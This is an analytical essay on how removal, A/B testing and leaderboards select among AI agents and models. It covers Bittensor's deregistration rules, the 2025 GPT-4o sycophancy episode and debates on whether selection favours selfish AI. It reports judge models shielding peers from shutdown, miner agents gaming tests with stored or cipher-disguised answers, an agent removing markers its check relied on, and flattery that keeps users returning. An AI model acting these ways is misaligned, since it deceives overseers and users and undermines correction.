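In the first Emergence World, an agent called Mira cast the deciding vote for its own removal. Emergence AI reports that Mira described this in its diary as "the only remaining act of agency that preserves coherence". A single case can't show how often agents would do this, and the model may have been continuing a dramatic story. The same caution applies to agents that appear to resist removal.

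Agents may also protect one another. Researchers reported in 2026 that models acting as judges sometimes raised another agent's score above the shutdown threshold. An operator that lets agents grade each other could keep a poor performer running even if that agent did nothing to avoid shutdown.

Selection can make survival-seeking common even if most agents start without it. Suppose one agent in ten has a prompt that leads it to guard its balance. These agents have a 95 per cent chance of passing each review, compared with 80 per cent for the others. If the operator replaces disconnected agents with copies of randomly chosen survivors, the agents that guard their balances will make up about 38 per cent of the population after ten reviews and 78 per cent after 20.

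## Bittensor, a live network that removes its lowest earners

Bittensor is a public network in which people run AI programs and other computing services in return for cryptocurrency. Anyone can join, but places are limited. Once they are all taken, a newcomer replaces the participant that earns least. The network has applied this rule to many thousands of accounts, so it provides evidence on a much larger scale than experiments with ten or twenty agents.

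### How the network judges and pays

The network consists of subnets, each for one task, such as generating images or predicting how proteins fold. Within a subnet, miners do the work, validators judge it, and the owner writes the rules for the task and the scoring. The network pays all three in newly created currency. These payments, called emissions, don't depend on sales to customers. *Common Risk Factors in Decentralized AI Subnets* (Maymin, 2026) reports that miners receive 41 per cent of a subnet's emissions, validators 41 per cent and the owner 18 per cent. In March 2026 emissions came to about $1.2 million a day across 128 subnets.

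A validator's influence depends on its stake, the currency that it and its backers have committed to it. *Bittensor Protocol* (Lui and Sun, 2025) describes the scoring method, called Yuma Consensus. For each miner, the network finds the highest score that validators with at least half the stake gave or exceeded, and cuts any higher score to that level. It then weights the scores by stake and adds them up. A miner's share of the miners' emissions is its total divided by the sum of all the miners' totals.

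Suppose each validator divides 100 points among the miners. Three validators, with 30, 40 and 30 per cent of the stake, give one miner 9, 6 and 5 points. Validators with 70 per cent of the stake gave the miner at least 6, but only 30 per cent gave it 9, so the network cuts the 9 to 6. The miner's total is 0.3 × 6 + 0.4 × 6 + 0.3 × 5 = 5.7. A validator that favours a miner can't raise the miner's pay very far on its own unless it holds half the stake.

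The network repeats this calculation about every 72 minutes. Validators earn more if they have more stake and if their scores are close to the consensus. The second condition reduces the earnings of validators that favour their friends, but also of validators that are right when the others are wrong.

### How a miner loses its place

A typical subnet has 256 places, of which validators can hold at most 64. An operator pays a nonrefundable fee to enter. The fee rises with each registration and then falls over time. The newcomer takes a free place if there is one. If the subnet is full, the software replaces the participant with the lowest emissions, though recent arrivals are exempt. It compares miners and validators with each other on emissions alone.

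The number of removals therefore depends on how many people want to join. A poor miner can stay indefinitely in a subnet that nobody wants to join, while a fairly good one may be removed from a popular subnet.

A new miner is immune from removal for a period because it starts with no emissions, and the next registration would otherwise usually remove it before the validators had tested it. Bittensor's documentation page *immunity_period* gives the default as 4,096 blocks. The network adds a block of records every 12 seconds, so the default lasts about 13.7 hours. Subnet owners can change it.

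If two participants tie for the lowest emissions, the software removes the one that registered earlier. The subnet owner's place is permanently immune. If a removal would leave ten or fewer participants outside immunity, the software removes the lowest earner among the immune ones instead. If it finds no candidate, the registration fails.

The tie-break matters most in subnets where the best miner takes all the miners' emissions. Every other miner earns nothing, so they all tie and the software removes the one that has been there longest, even if it is the second-best. Selection in such a subnet comes almost entirely from rewarding the winner, much as in Smaldino and McElreath's model, where laboratories were removed according to age and only copying depended on success.

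Immunity also shifts the risk of removal to established participants. If new miners register quickly enough, most of the subnet becomes immune and each removal has to come from the few miners that are not. With the default immunity period, about 245 of 256 places would be immune if someone registered about every three minutes. With a 48-hour period, one registration every 12 minutes would be enough to have roughly the same effect. The software might then remove an established miner that performs better than most of the immune ones.

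A short immunity period gives validators little time to gather evidence. The default lasts about 11 scoring rounds. Telling an 80 per cent success rate from 75 per cent takes about 1,090 tasks, so a validator would have to give each newcomer nearly 100 tasks per round.

### Removing whole subnets

The network also selects among subnets. According to Bittensor's *Subnet Deregistration*, it has room for 128. When all the places are full and someone registers a new subnet, the software removes the existing subnet whose token has the lowest average price over time, with recent prices weighted more heavily. New subnets cannot be removed during their first four months. Bittensor introduced this rule in September 2025.

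The software can remove at most one subnet every two days, or about 60 during one immunity period. Replacements alone can therefore fill at most about half the places with immune subnets, which avoids the problem that rapid registration causes among miners. But when a subnet closes, its miners lose their places in it, however good their work, and its token holders receive a share of the TAO, the network's main currency, that the subnet held.

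The price of a subnet's token measures investors' demand. Each subnet has a pool of TAO and the subnet's tokens, and the price is the amount of TAO divided by the number of tokens. When someone buys tokens, TAO enters the pool and tokens leave it, keeping the product of the two amounts constant.

For example, a pool of 1,000 TAO and 10,000 tokens gives a price of 0.1 TAO per token. If someone spends 100 TAO on tokens, the pool then holds 1,100 TAO and about 9,091 tokens. The price rises by 21 per cent to 0.121 TAO, even though no miner's work has improved. In a pool ten times as large, the same purchase raises the price by only 2 per cent.

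The price also depends on how many tokens are in the pool. A pool with 10,000 TAO and 200,000 tokens has a price of 0.05, while one with 5,000 TAO and 50,000 tokens has a price of 0.1. The rule would remove the first subnet before the second, although the first subnet's pool contains twice as much TAO.

Investors have a reason to find out which subnets produce something useful, so the price may contain information about quality. But the price can also rise because it has risen before. Maymin points out that subnets that attract more capital receive more emissions, which creates a feedback loop. Between February 2025 and March 2026, the third of subnets whose tokens had gained most over the previous 30 days outperformed the third that had gained least by an average of 0.68 per cent a day before trading costs. A feedback loop would produce this pattern, but improving subnets could produce it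 too. Maymin discloses co-owning a project on the network.

### Whether better miners earn more

Removing the lowest earners can improve the work only if emissions reflect its quality. Lui and Sun tested this with 6,664,830 daily records from 64 subnets, covering March 2023 to February 2025 and 121,567 accounts. Within each subnet, they calculated how closely reward, stake and performance were correlated:

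| | Reward and stake | Reward and performance | Stake and performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miners | 0.50 to 0.80 | 0.10 to 0.30 | About 0 |
| Validators | 0.80 to 0.95 | About 0.50 | 0.45 to 0.65 |

They conclude that stake overwhelmingly determines rewards and that the network pays little for quality. The figures do not fully support this conclusion for miners.

The measure of performance is trust, a score that comes from the validators, and nobody tested the miners' work independently. Bittensor's documentation describes trust as a proportion of validators, so it may depend more on how many validators support a miner than on how highly they rate it. A miner that every validator considers mediocre could then have high trust and low pay.

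The correlation between performance and reward can also be weak when reward depends strictly on performance. Suppose 192 miners have evenly spaced performance scores and only the best one earns anything. The correlation is then about 0.12, within the range that Lui and Sun found. At least one subnet in their data gave its best miner the entire reward for a time, and many others may have paid very unequally.

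Stake may be a result of high rewards instead of their cause. Lui and Sun's formula for a miner's pay includes the validators' stakes but not the miner's own, so the miner's stake has no direct effect. But if one miner earns 10 TAO a day and another earns 1, and both keep their earnings as stake, after 100 days the first will have 1,000 TAO and the second 100. Stake and reward will then be closely correlated even though neither miner's stake increased its rewards. A rich operator could still gain an advantage by running a validator that favours its own miners.

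Lui and Sun's findings about concentration don't depend on the trust score. In the median subnet, the richest 1 per cent of accounts held about 90 per cent of the stake. This figure exaggerates the inequality because most miners need no stake, but among validators alone, the top 1 per cent still held about two thirds of the stake. In more than half of the subnets, fewer than 1 per cent of accounts could control a majority of the stake. Because half the stake is enough to set the consensus, a small group could decide what miners earn and therefore which ones are removed.

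To reduce this power, Lui and Sun propose capping each account's effective stake at the 88th percentile. In their simulations, it then took about 20 per cent of accounts to form a majority, instead of 1 or 2 per cent. A large holder could get around the cap by dividing its stake among several accounts. Lui and Sun also propose including trust in the formula for miners' pay. This strengthened the link between performance and reward in their tests, but it was bound to, because they measured performance by trust.

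Both researchers work for FLock.io, another company in decentralised AI, which may benefit if Bittensor looks flawed. More seriously, their data end on 12 February 2025, the day before the network introduced subnet tokens and changed how it divides emissions among subnets. Maymin's later data cover the prices of those tokens but not the pay of individual miners, so they can't show whether better miners earn more under the newer rules.

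### Validators that copy each other

Validators need time and computing power to test miners, but the scores they submit are public. A validator can skip the tests, read the other validators' scores and submit the stake-weighted median. Bittensor's *The Weight Copying Problem* explains that a copier can earn more per unit of stake than any honest validator, because it predicts the consensus better than a validator who sometimes disagrees with the others.

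This creates a second kind of selection, among the validators who score miners. TAO holders can stake their tokens with a validator for a share of its earnings, so they have a reason to choose the one with the highest return. If validators who copy others' scores pay best, they attract more stake and gain more influence over miners' scores. Poor miners may then keep their places for longer. Good new miners are at particular risk, because copiers have no earlier scores to copy for them and their immunity may run out before enough validators have tested them.

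Bittensor uses a procedure called commit-reveal to counter validators who copy others' scores. Validators submit encrypted scores, and the network publishes them only after a delay. A copier has to use old scores, so it falls behind the consensus if the miners' ranking has changed.

*Weight Copying in Bittensor* (2024), a working paper from Opentensor, the organisation that developed the network, simulated weight copying with about two days of records from 30 subnets, adding to each a copier with 5 per cent of the stake. In 20 subnets, a long enough delay reduced the copier's return below that of the median validator. In the other ten, no delay up to 22.8 hours did so.

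A copier that earns less than the median may still have no reason to stop. It could instead delegate its stake to an honest validator, which would typically take 18 per cent of the return as commission. Copying therefore remains worthwhile unless it earns less than 82 per cent of what an honest validator earns, and the copier's return didn't fall that low in any of the 30 subnets. Liu, Yu and Steeves (2024), in *Solving the Free-Rider Problem in Bittensor*, report from similar simulations that delays of up to 18 hours reduced the copier's relative return by 0 to 11 per cent.

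The delay also makes removal less fair. If a newcomer's immunity expires before the network reveals its scores, the software can remove the newcomer without counting any of its work. In two of the 20 subnets where the delay worked, it had to last 6,840 blocks to work against the copier, but immunity lasted only 5,000. Opentensor advises lengthening immunity by the same amount as the delay, which leaves fewer established miners eligible for each removal.

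Opentensor also proposed a second penalty, liquid alpha. A validator's earnings from a miner build up gradually, and liquid alpha changes the speed so that validators gain more from recognising an improving miner early. In a simulation in *Amplifying the Weight-copying Penalty in Bittensor* (2024), liquid alpha cut a copier's payment by about a quarter after a large change in one miner's performance. After a small change, the cut was only 6 per cent, and from the eighth round onwards liquid alpha helped the copier.

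Copiers also found a weakness in the procedure. Earlier versions required validators to reveal their own scores, so a validator could wait to see the others' scores and keep its own hidden if revealing them would lower its earnings. According to Bittensor's *Commit Reveal*, the network now decrypts all the scores automatically. In October 2025 the procedure was still off unless a subnet's owner turned it on.

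Neither remedy works well if the ranking of miners hardly changes, because old scores are then nearly as good as new ones. Bittensor's guide says that nothing can prevent copying in that case and advises owners to set tasks that demand continual improvement. TAO Daily's *TrustedStake Pledges to Fight Weight Copying* reports that TrustedStake, a company that places people's TAO with validators, claimed in August 2025 that the difference in returns between copiers and other validators had become negligible. If so, copiers still make more profit, because they earn about the same without paying for the tests.

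### Miners that score well without doing the work

The best-documented case of gaming by miners comes from a subnet for shopping agents. In *How We Stop Miners From Abusing Our Incentive Mechanism*, Schilbe describes how his team invited miners to submit agents, which validators tested on simulated shopping tasks. Within weeks, the leading agents were scoring over 90 per cent without shopping, by recognising the test questions and returning stored product numbers.

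At first, the answers appeared in plain text in the agents' code. After the team began checking for this, some miners disguised the product numbers with a simple cipher. Others put words from the test questions in their agents' instructions. The team concluded that better detection would never be enough, since both the questions and the agents' code were public.

The team then divided the contest into two stages. Agents first have to pass a qualifying round on public problems, where the passing score depends on the previous winner's score. Those that pass compete on new problems of the same kinds, with different products and conditions, so stored answers are useless. The team also began using a language model to check each agent's reasoning and lower the score if the reasoning is missing or looks fake.

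Schilbe reports that agents with good qualifying scores also did well on the hidden problems in the first three races, but he gives no figures. The hidden problems are probably the stronger protection, as long as the team can keep writing new ones and nobody leaks them. The reasoning check gives miners a new metric to game, because an agent could write a convincing comparison of products it never examined. The check could also take points from an honest agent that reaches the right answer in few words.

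Ridges AI runs a contest for coding agents that comes closer to the full loop of selection and copying. Validators score the agents on software problems from SWE-bench, and the owner of the best agent receives all the emissions for miners once the team has checked the agent's code. Miners build their next entries from copies of the top agents, so the winner's traits pass to later agents, though people choose what to copy and change.

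Easy copying also made it easy to claim rewards for someone else's work. IQ.wiki's *Ridges AI*, a less reliable source than the project's own records, reports that a group exploited the system in September 2025, and that the team then began withholding each agent's code until after its evaluation. TAO Daily's *Subnet 62 Ridges* describes another new rule, under which an agent has to beat the leader by a clear margin that shrinks over time. A copy with trivial changes can no longer win by luck, but small real improvements may also go unpaid until the margin has shrunk.

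Ridges also added a second set of coding problems. IQ.wiki reports that scores fell from a high of 88 per cent to about 17 or 18 per cent on a mixed benchmark. The agents may have suited the original problems too closely, or the new ones may have been harder. Telling these explanations apart would require scores from an agent that had not been selected for its performance on either set, and the excerpted figures don't include any.

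The company Macrocosmos changed its subnet for training language models more radically. Each miner used to train a complete model, and the miner with the best model took all the rewards. Quinque, Aboudib and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivised Orchestrated Training Architecture (IOTA)*, say this encouraged miners to hoard models. In the new design, miners train parts of one shared model and earn a fixed amount for each unit of work. Validators check a miner by repeating part of its work, and the miner doesn't know when it is being checked.

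That makes it harder for miners to behave well only during a test, as the organisms in Ofria's experiment did. But a validator can check the work only if every miner follows the same procedure, so Macrocosmos no longer lets miners try their own training methods. Selection can still favour faster and more reliable hardware, but it can no longer find better training methods.

### The people behind the miners

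People run most miners, unlike the agents in Spore.fun that paid for their own computing. Liu and colleagues counted more than 8,600 expert participants in October 2024, including miners, validators and subnet designers. Bittensor's guide advises new miners to choose a subnet that suits their expertise and hardware. Removing the lowest earners therefore selects among people, equipment and money as well as software.

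An operator can also replace a miner's program without giving up the miner's place. If a miner rises from 180th to 20th because its operator rewrote the code, the subnet improves without any removal. The operator may have acted out of fear of removal, so incentives and learning operate alongside selection. Similarly, the people running the shopping miners responded to the first checks by turning to ciphers. Removal doesn't necessarily eliminate a program either, because its operator can pay the fee and try again.

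People also intervene in selection. Crucible Labs, which runs a validator, expects subnet owners who confirm an exploit to pause registration until they have fixed it. The pause stops all payments in the subnet. Bittensor's *Subnet Code of Conduct (Draft)* describes how validators punish harmful subnets by destroying the miners' emissions, which costs good miners as much as bad ones. According to Blockworks' *Bittensor Token Transparency Filing*, only a small group of organisations can upgrade the blockchain, and so change the removal rules.

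No subnet appears to have run a neutral control to measure how much removing the lowest earners contributes. An owner could approximate one by running two similar subnets with the same payments, where newcomers replace the lowest earner in one and a randomly chosen miner in the other. If both improved equally, the operators' own efforts and the pay would explain the improvement, and disconnecting the lowest earners would have added little.

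## Choosing model versions by user response and leaderboard rank

In Bittensor, validators judge the miners. A chatbot company can instead let its users, who may not know they are judging, determine which version of a model stays online. An A/B test is one round of selection in a population of two versions. The company randomly assigns each user to one version and compares a metric such as the share of users who return the next day. The better-scoring version then goes to everyone and the other goes offline.

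Random assignment gives both versions a similar mix of easy and hard questions, and a large company has enough users to make luck a minor problem. Suppose half of all users return the next day and the company wants to detect a rise of half a percentage point. The formula used for the customer-service agents gives about 157,000 users per version. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people a week used ChatGPT in spring 2025, so the test would need less than 0.1 per cent of them. But if flattery brings people back, a more precise test makes the company more likely to choose the more flattering version.

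A company can also train a model on the same feedback, adjusting its weights to make highly rated replies more likely. An A/B test only determines which finished version people get, without changing any weights.

Training and selection can both increase flattery, and their effects add up. Suppose the current version flatters users in 10 per cent of its replies. The company trains five candidates partly on users' ratings, and these flatter users in 11, 12, 14, 16 and 17 per cent of replies, an average of 14. If the most flattering candidate wins the A/B test, training accounts for 4 points of the 7-point rise and selection for the other 3. Selection would continue even if the company removed the ratings from training. If the candidates then ranged from 7 to 13 per cent, the one at 13 would still win the same test.

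### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company came to release the update.

The problem began in training, when OpenAI combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including a new reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes these changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

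OpenAI then had to choose between the update and the version already online. The update generally did well on offline evaluations, which use prepared sets of test questions, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt "slightly off", but OpenAI's pre-release checks included no specific test for sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because of the positive response from users, a decision it later described as the wrong call.

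By Sunday 27 April, the company could see that the model was misbehaving. It changed the system prompt that night and on Monday began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) is a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Engineers made many candidate updates and A/B tested a handful with the best intelligence and safety scores. The winner was a version employees called HH. Four employees said users preferred its replies and were more likely to come back to it daily.

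This fits OpenAI's account, which lists "usage patterns" among its A/B metrics but doesn't mention daily return. The accounts differ more about the warnings. OpenAI says its hands-on testing didn't explicitly flag sycophancy, but three employees told the Times that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss it.

Neither account includes HH's margin of victory or how sycophantic the losing candidates were, so nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much selection added to the sycophancy that training had produced. If all the candidates were equally sycophantic, the A/B test did harm only by leading OpenAI to release one of them.

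The March version that OpenAI rolled back to, called GG, was also sycophantic. OpenAI didn't go back further because that would have lost improvements in mathematics, science and coding.

Users' preferences had also helped to make GPT-4o the default model a year earlier. *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off* (Low, 2025) reproduces a Wall Street Journal report in which people who worked on the model said that early versions, trained heavily on users' choices between pairs of answers, improved little in science or reasoning. But these versions did far better than expected on LM Arena, a public leaderboard where people make the same kind of choice. Engineers therefore kept using this training method for later updates, despite warnings from some colleagues, so selection favoured the method as well as the model.

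### What OpenAI changed

After the rollback, OpenAI said it would treat problems with hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as reasons to block a launch, even if the evidence was qualitative and the A/B results looked good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, give hands-on testing more weight and announce even subtle updates. It said it would sometimes let volunteers try a version before release.

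OpenAI had already said it would give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. That could reduce flattery if users tire of it after a few weeks, but not if they come to depend on it and stay satisfied.

GPT-5, which became the default in August 2025, seems to have been safer. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Common Sense Media and psychiatrists at Stanford found it better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health issues, although it missed harmful patterns that developed over long conversations. OpenAI had also changed its training, so the comparison doesn't show what the new release rules contributed. Better evidence would be a version that OpenAI blocked for its behaviour after it won its A/B test, but neither newspaper describes one.

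The company soon had a commercial reason to make its models warmer again. The Information reports that ChatGPT's growth began to slow after the release of GPT-5, which some users found colder. In October, the head of ChatGPT told employees that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of raising daily active users 5 per cent by the end of the year. OpenAI's leaders later told investors that growth had recovered thanks to the warmer GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2.

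### Return visits and real help

If companies choose updates partly by how often people return, they may choose versions that are better at keeping users than at helping them. Almost any update changes several behaviours at once, and some of those behaviours can bring people back without helping them. Examples are flattery, an offer to continue after a complete answer, a confident guess instead of "I don't know", and encouragement to treat the chatbot as a friend.

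Suppose one version answers a tax question fully in one day, while another spreads the same answer over three. The slower version gets three daily visits instead of one, so an A/B test on daily visits will favour it.

Selecting models by daily use can also count against better answers. In December 2025, OpenAI withdrew a router that automatically sent some free users' questions to reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. The Decoder reports, citing a source familiar with the situation, that the router had reduced daily use because these models can take minutes to respond. They also cost more to run, so daily use may not have been the only reason for the withdrawal.

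OpenAI's spokesperson told the Times that the company pays attention to return visits because they show that ChatGPT is useful. This is often true, since a chatbot that gives bad answers will lose users to its competitors. But when OpenAI and MIT surveyed more than 4,000 users and followed 981 people for a month, those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. MIT Media Lab cautions that such correlations are not causal; lonely people may use chatbots more.

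Another objection is that A/B tests are too weak to have much effect. This is reasonable for A/B tests on their own, but less so when training has already made the candidates more flattering. A choice between two versions provides at most one bit of information, while training can draw on millions of comparisons. Small choices can still accumulate. If flattery has a correlation of 0.2 with the metric among candidates, choosing the higher-scoring of two candidates raises flattery by about 0.11 standard deviations on average. Ten such tests raise it by about 1.1 standard deviations, provided that each new pair descends from the last winner and varies as much as the first pair did. Training could produce a change of that size in a single update.

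Averages can also hide serious harm to a few people. OpenAI estimated after GPT-5's release that 0.07 per cent of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. In a test group of 157,000, that would be about 110 people. If a new version doubled that number and all the additional people came back the next day, the return rate would rise by at most 0.07 percentage points. The test would probably miss a rise that small, and if the rise were detected, it would count as an improvement.

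A company could look for these problems by testing whether each candidate corrects users' mistakes, admits ignorance, stops once it has answered the question, and recommends a competitor's free product when that is the best choice. It could then compare the winners and losers of many A/B tests on these measures. If the winners did consistently worse, selection would be favouring retention over help. As a control, the company could sometimes release a randomly chosen finalist, as long as all the finalists had passed its safety checks.

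Such tests need to cover different topics separately. The programmer Willison quotes figures that Anthropic published in 2026. An automatic classifier found sycophancy in 9 per cent of conversations overall in which people asked Claude for personal guidance, but in 25 per cent of those about relationships and 38 per cent of those about spirituality.

### Attachment that keeps a version online

Users can also keep a version online by protesting its removal. OpenAI removed GPT-4o for most ChatGPT users when it launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, then restored it for paying subscribers within days. OpenAI (2026) explained that some subscribers needed more time to move their work to another model and preferred GPT-4o's conversational style and warmth. The model stayed in ChatGPT until 13 February 2026.

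*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English-language posts from nine days of the August protest. About 27 per cent expressed an attachment to GPT-4o, for example as a friend or companion, and 13 per cent described relying on it for work. The posts came from only 381 accounts, and people may exaggerate their feelings in public, so these figures don't describe its users in general.

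*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports one researcher's warning that a model trained for emotional attunement can lead people to oppose its removal. This can happen even if the model doesn't seek its own survival. If training on user approval also makes users more attached to the model, the most sycophantic versions may be the hardest to withdraw.

OpenAI retired GPT-4o when 0.1 per cent of users still chose it each day. That share probably understates demand, because the company had restored the model only for paying subscribers. Even so, 0.1 per cent of ChatGPT's roughly 900 million weekly users would be about 900,000 people.

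*The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) studied 61,846 posts from August 2025 to March 2026 and found that users also objected to changes made while GPT-4o was online. From September 2025, ChatGPT could move a sensitive conversation to another model, whichever model the user had chosen. OpenAI could therefore keep GPT-4o available while using it less in the conversations that worried the company most.

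Disconnecting a model version doesn't eliminate its traits if people copy them into other versions. Some of GPT-4o's traits remained after OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT. OpenAI said users' feedback had directly shaped the personalities of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes how users tried to recreate the model before it disappeared.

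### The best of many private variants

On LM Arena, formerly called Chatbot Arena, people enter a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the one they prefer. The site converts the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, in which the difference between two scores determines how often one model should beat the other. On the usual scale, a model with a 50-point lead should win about 57 per cent of the time, and one with a 100-point lead about 64 per cent.

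Companies can also use the leaderboard to choose between versions before release. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, examined data from 2 million contests and found that Meta had tested 27 private variants before its Llama 4 release. A company could publish the best variant's score and withhold the rest. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which enters its own models on the leaderboard.

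The best score among several variants is partly luck. Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of one model, which scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so identical copies would differ by 17 points or more about one time in four. With the same margin, the best of 27 identical variants would score about 20 points too high on average. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059, a gap that probably reflects some real difference as well as luck.

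The size of the advantage is disputed. Singh and colleagues estimate from a simulation that testing 20 variants raises the best score by about 50 points, although a summary in the same paper gives about 100 points for ten variants. Arena, which runs the leaderboard, replied that the simulated variants differed by an arbitrary amount. Arena puts the effect at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and expects it to disappear as new votes arrive.

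Arena's figure is plausible if luck is the only advantage. A score from 3,000 votes between evenly matched models has a standard error of about 6 points, so the best of 50 equal variants would score about 14 points too high. New votes would correct this error, but they wouldn't remove an advantage from real differences between the variants. Arena considers it useful to help companies find their best models. Singh and colleagues object that some companies tested many variants while academic laboratories tested none. Arena says its policy has been public since March 2024 and any company can submit as many variants as the site has capacity for.

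A variant that voters prefer may not be better at other work. Singh and colleagues found that adding leaderboard data to a model's training raised its win rate on ArenaHard, a related test, from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent, but gave limited benefits on other tasks. Arena points out that ArenaHard has only 500 questions and uses a language model as judge, so the result may not apply to human votes. Entering more variants also gives a company more prompts to train on, so success in selection can affect later training.

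The leaderboard also removes models. Singh and colleagues found that 205 of 243 public models had almost stopped appearing in contests, although the site officially listed only 47 as retired. They recommend publishing every removal and every private score, and limiting each company to perhaps three private variants at a time.

Arena agreed to mark retired models clearly but did not agree to publish scores for unreleased ones. If a company had tested more than ten variants in parallel, Arena also planned to label the released model's score provisional until the model had received 2,000 new votes after release. A company that tested exactly ten would avoid the label, though with 2,000 votes each, the best of ten equally good variants would still score about 12 points too high.

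Developers have continued to target the leaderboard. In December 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees to make "better use of user signals" and said the company should top rankings like LM Arena. OpenAI says it balances this feedback with expert review and other tests. Those tests are important because a leaderboard based on users' preferences is unlikely to reveal a flaw that users like.

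## Whether performance selection will become natural selection

In nearly all the systems described so far, companies, users, validators or experimenters made the selection or wrote the rule for it. Natural selection needs no chosen metric, because variants that leave more successors become more common whatever the reason they leave more, as the parasites did in Tierra, Tom Ray's world of self-copying programs. Biologists, philosophers and AI researchers disagree about whether competition among AI agents will become natural selection, and whether that would make the agents dangerous.

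### The argument that selection favours selfish agents

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks, a researcher at the Center for AI Safety, begins with Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection and claims that AI agents will meet all of them. Most of the other papers respond to his argument.

He expects variation because individuals, companies and armies want different things from their agents and will customise them. Varied groups also tend to make better decisions and are less likely to fail all at once. He therefore thinks a population of many agents is more likely than a single dominant agent.

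Heredity, which Hendrycks calls retention, can come from copying an agent, modifying an earlier version or imitating a rival's behaviour. Even developers who train a model from scratch reuse earlier architectures and data. Competition produces differential fitness, since some agents will attract more users and imitators than others. Being useful helps an agent spread, but he points out that appearing useful also helps.

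These three premises imply that some traits will spread, but not which ones. Hendrycks therefore adds that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development and that it tends to favour selfish behaviour, by which he means behaviour that helps an agent's own information spread, often at the expense of others. An agent can be selfish in this sense without intending to be, as a liver fluke is when it drives an infected ant up a blade of grass, where a cow can eat it.

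His main example concerns the limits companies place on their agents. An agent told "don't get caught breaking the law" has every option open to an agent told "don't break the law", plus a few more. It may rarely use them, but it does better when breaking the law would help and nobody would notice.

Even a small advantage compounds over many rounds. Suppose 1 per cent of agents break a rule when it benefits them, and therefore leave 1 per cent more copies per round than the rest. They will make up half the population after about 460 rounds. That takes nearly nine years if a round lasts a week, but less than three weeks if it lasts an hour. Hendrycks stresses this difference in speed and imagines millions of AI generations within a human lifetime.

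An agent can be copied in seconds, but selection also needs time for the variants to earn or lose something. Spore.fun's agents produced only four generations of offspring in about five months. A new generation every few minutes would therefore matter only where the agents' success also became clear within minutes.

Hendrycks thinks competition will weaken human control at the same time. Checking every decision an agent makes slows a company down, so he expects companies to remove checks after agents go months without a mistake, and then to give them larger decisions. If agents eventually design other agents, people will have less say over what the next generation is like. He also argues that the mechanisms behind human altruism, such as kinship, reciprocity and moral reasoning, might not make AI agents altruistic towards people. He accepts that unprecedented global coordination could prevent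 the competition.

Hendrycks defines selfishness so broadly that part of his conclusion is true almost automatically. He counts an AI that takes over a person's job as often selfish, and *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which restates his argument, also counts one that helps people to develop AIs they understand less well. In this sense, a spreadsheet that replaced clerks was selfish. Selection favours whatever helps an agent spread, but we would need further evidence to show that the winning agents will deceive people or resist correction.

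### Breeders and ecosystems

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, two evolutionary biologists and a computer scientist, published a version of the warning in the journal PNAS in April 2026. *Evolvable AI* discusses AI systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can evolve. It distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria for success and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises from an open environment.

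The company with the ticket dashboard is a breeder, even though its breeding goes wrong. Tierra comes closer to an ecosystem, because its programs copied themselves and competed for memory and computing time without a person scoring them. But Ray could have switched off the computer at any time. Spore.fun falls between the two, because its developers set the threshold for reproduction and kept a stop switch, while speculators determined which agents reached the threshold.

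In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, the philosopher Maarten Boudry says that Müller and colleagues consider the Darwin Gödel Machine, the archive of coding agents that edit their own code, a step towards the ecosystem scenario. He disagrees because people chose the programming tests that largely determined which agents had offspring. He is right that people were in control, but their control didn't make the results trustworthy. In the separate experiment on fake tool results, the agent with the highest score had removed the markers that the check relied on.

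Müller and colleagues accept that an agent population can evolve without being out of control. They do not go as far as Hendrycks, who claims that market competition already amounts to dangerous natural selection, but they think current research is bringing such selection closer. In their view, the danger could arise well before any AI matches human intelligence, and reaching that level matters less than whether agents can evolve towards greater complexity on their own.

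### The case for domestication

Boudry and the philosopher Simon Friederich replied to Hendrycks in *The Selfish Machine?* (2025). They don't deny that AI systems vary, inherit traits and spread at different rates, but they reject the conclusion that this will make the systems selfish. They use Godfrey-Smith's idea that a process can be more or less Darwinian in several respects, according to the abstract reproduced in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026). The more that intelligent people direct a process, the less it resembles natural selection in the wild.

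Boudry and Friederich compare AI development with the domestication of animals. Human Progress gives the example of dogs, which have evolved under human selection for millennia. Most breeds are friendly because breeders ruthlessly selected against aggression. Companies, customers and regulators likewise want AI that is helpful and obedient, so Boudry and Friederich see no reason to expect selfish traits even in a ruthless market. They agree, however, that superintelligent AIs that reproduced without human supervision could be a grave danger.

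In the earlier example, rule-breaking agents have a 1 per cent advantage, so domestication requires inspectors to find and remove about 1 per cent of them each round to stop them spreading. If inspectors remove 2 per cent, the rule-breakers gradually disappear. But if some hide so well that inspectors remove only half a per cent of them, those agents still spread, at about half the original speed. Hendrycks and his critics disagree partly about which of these removal rates is realistic, and nobody has measured them.

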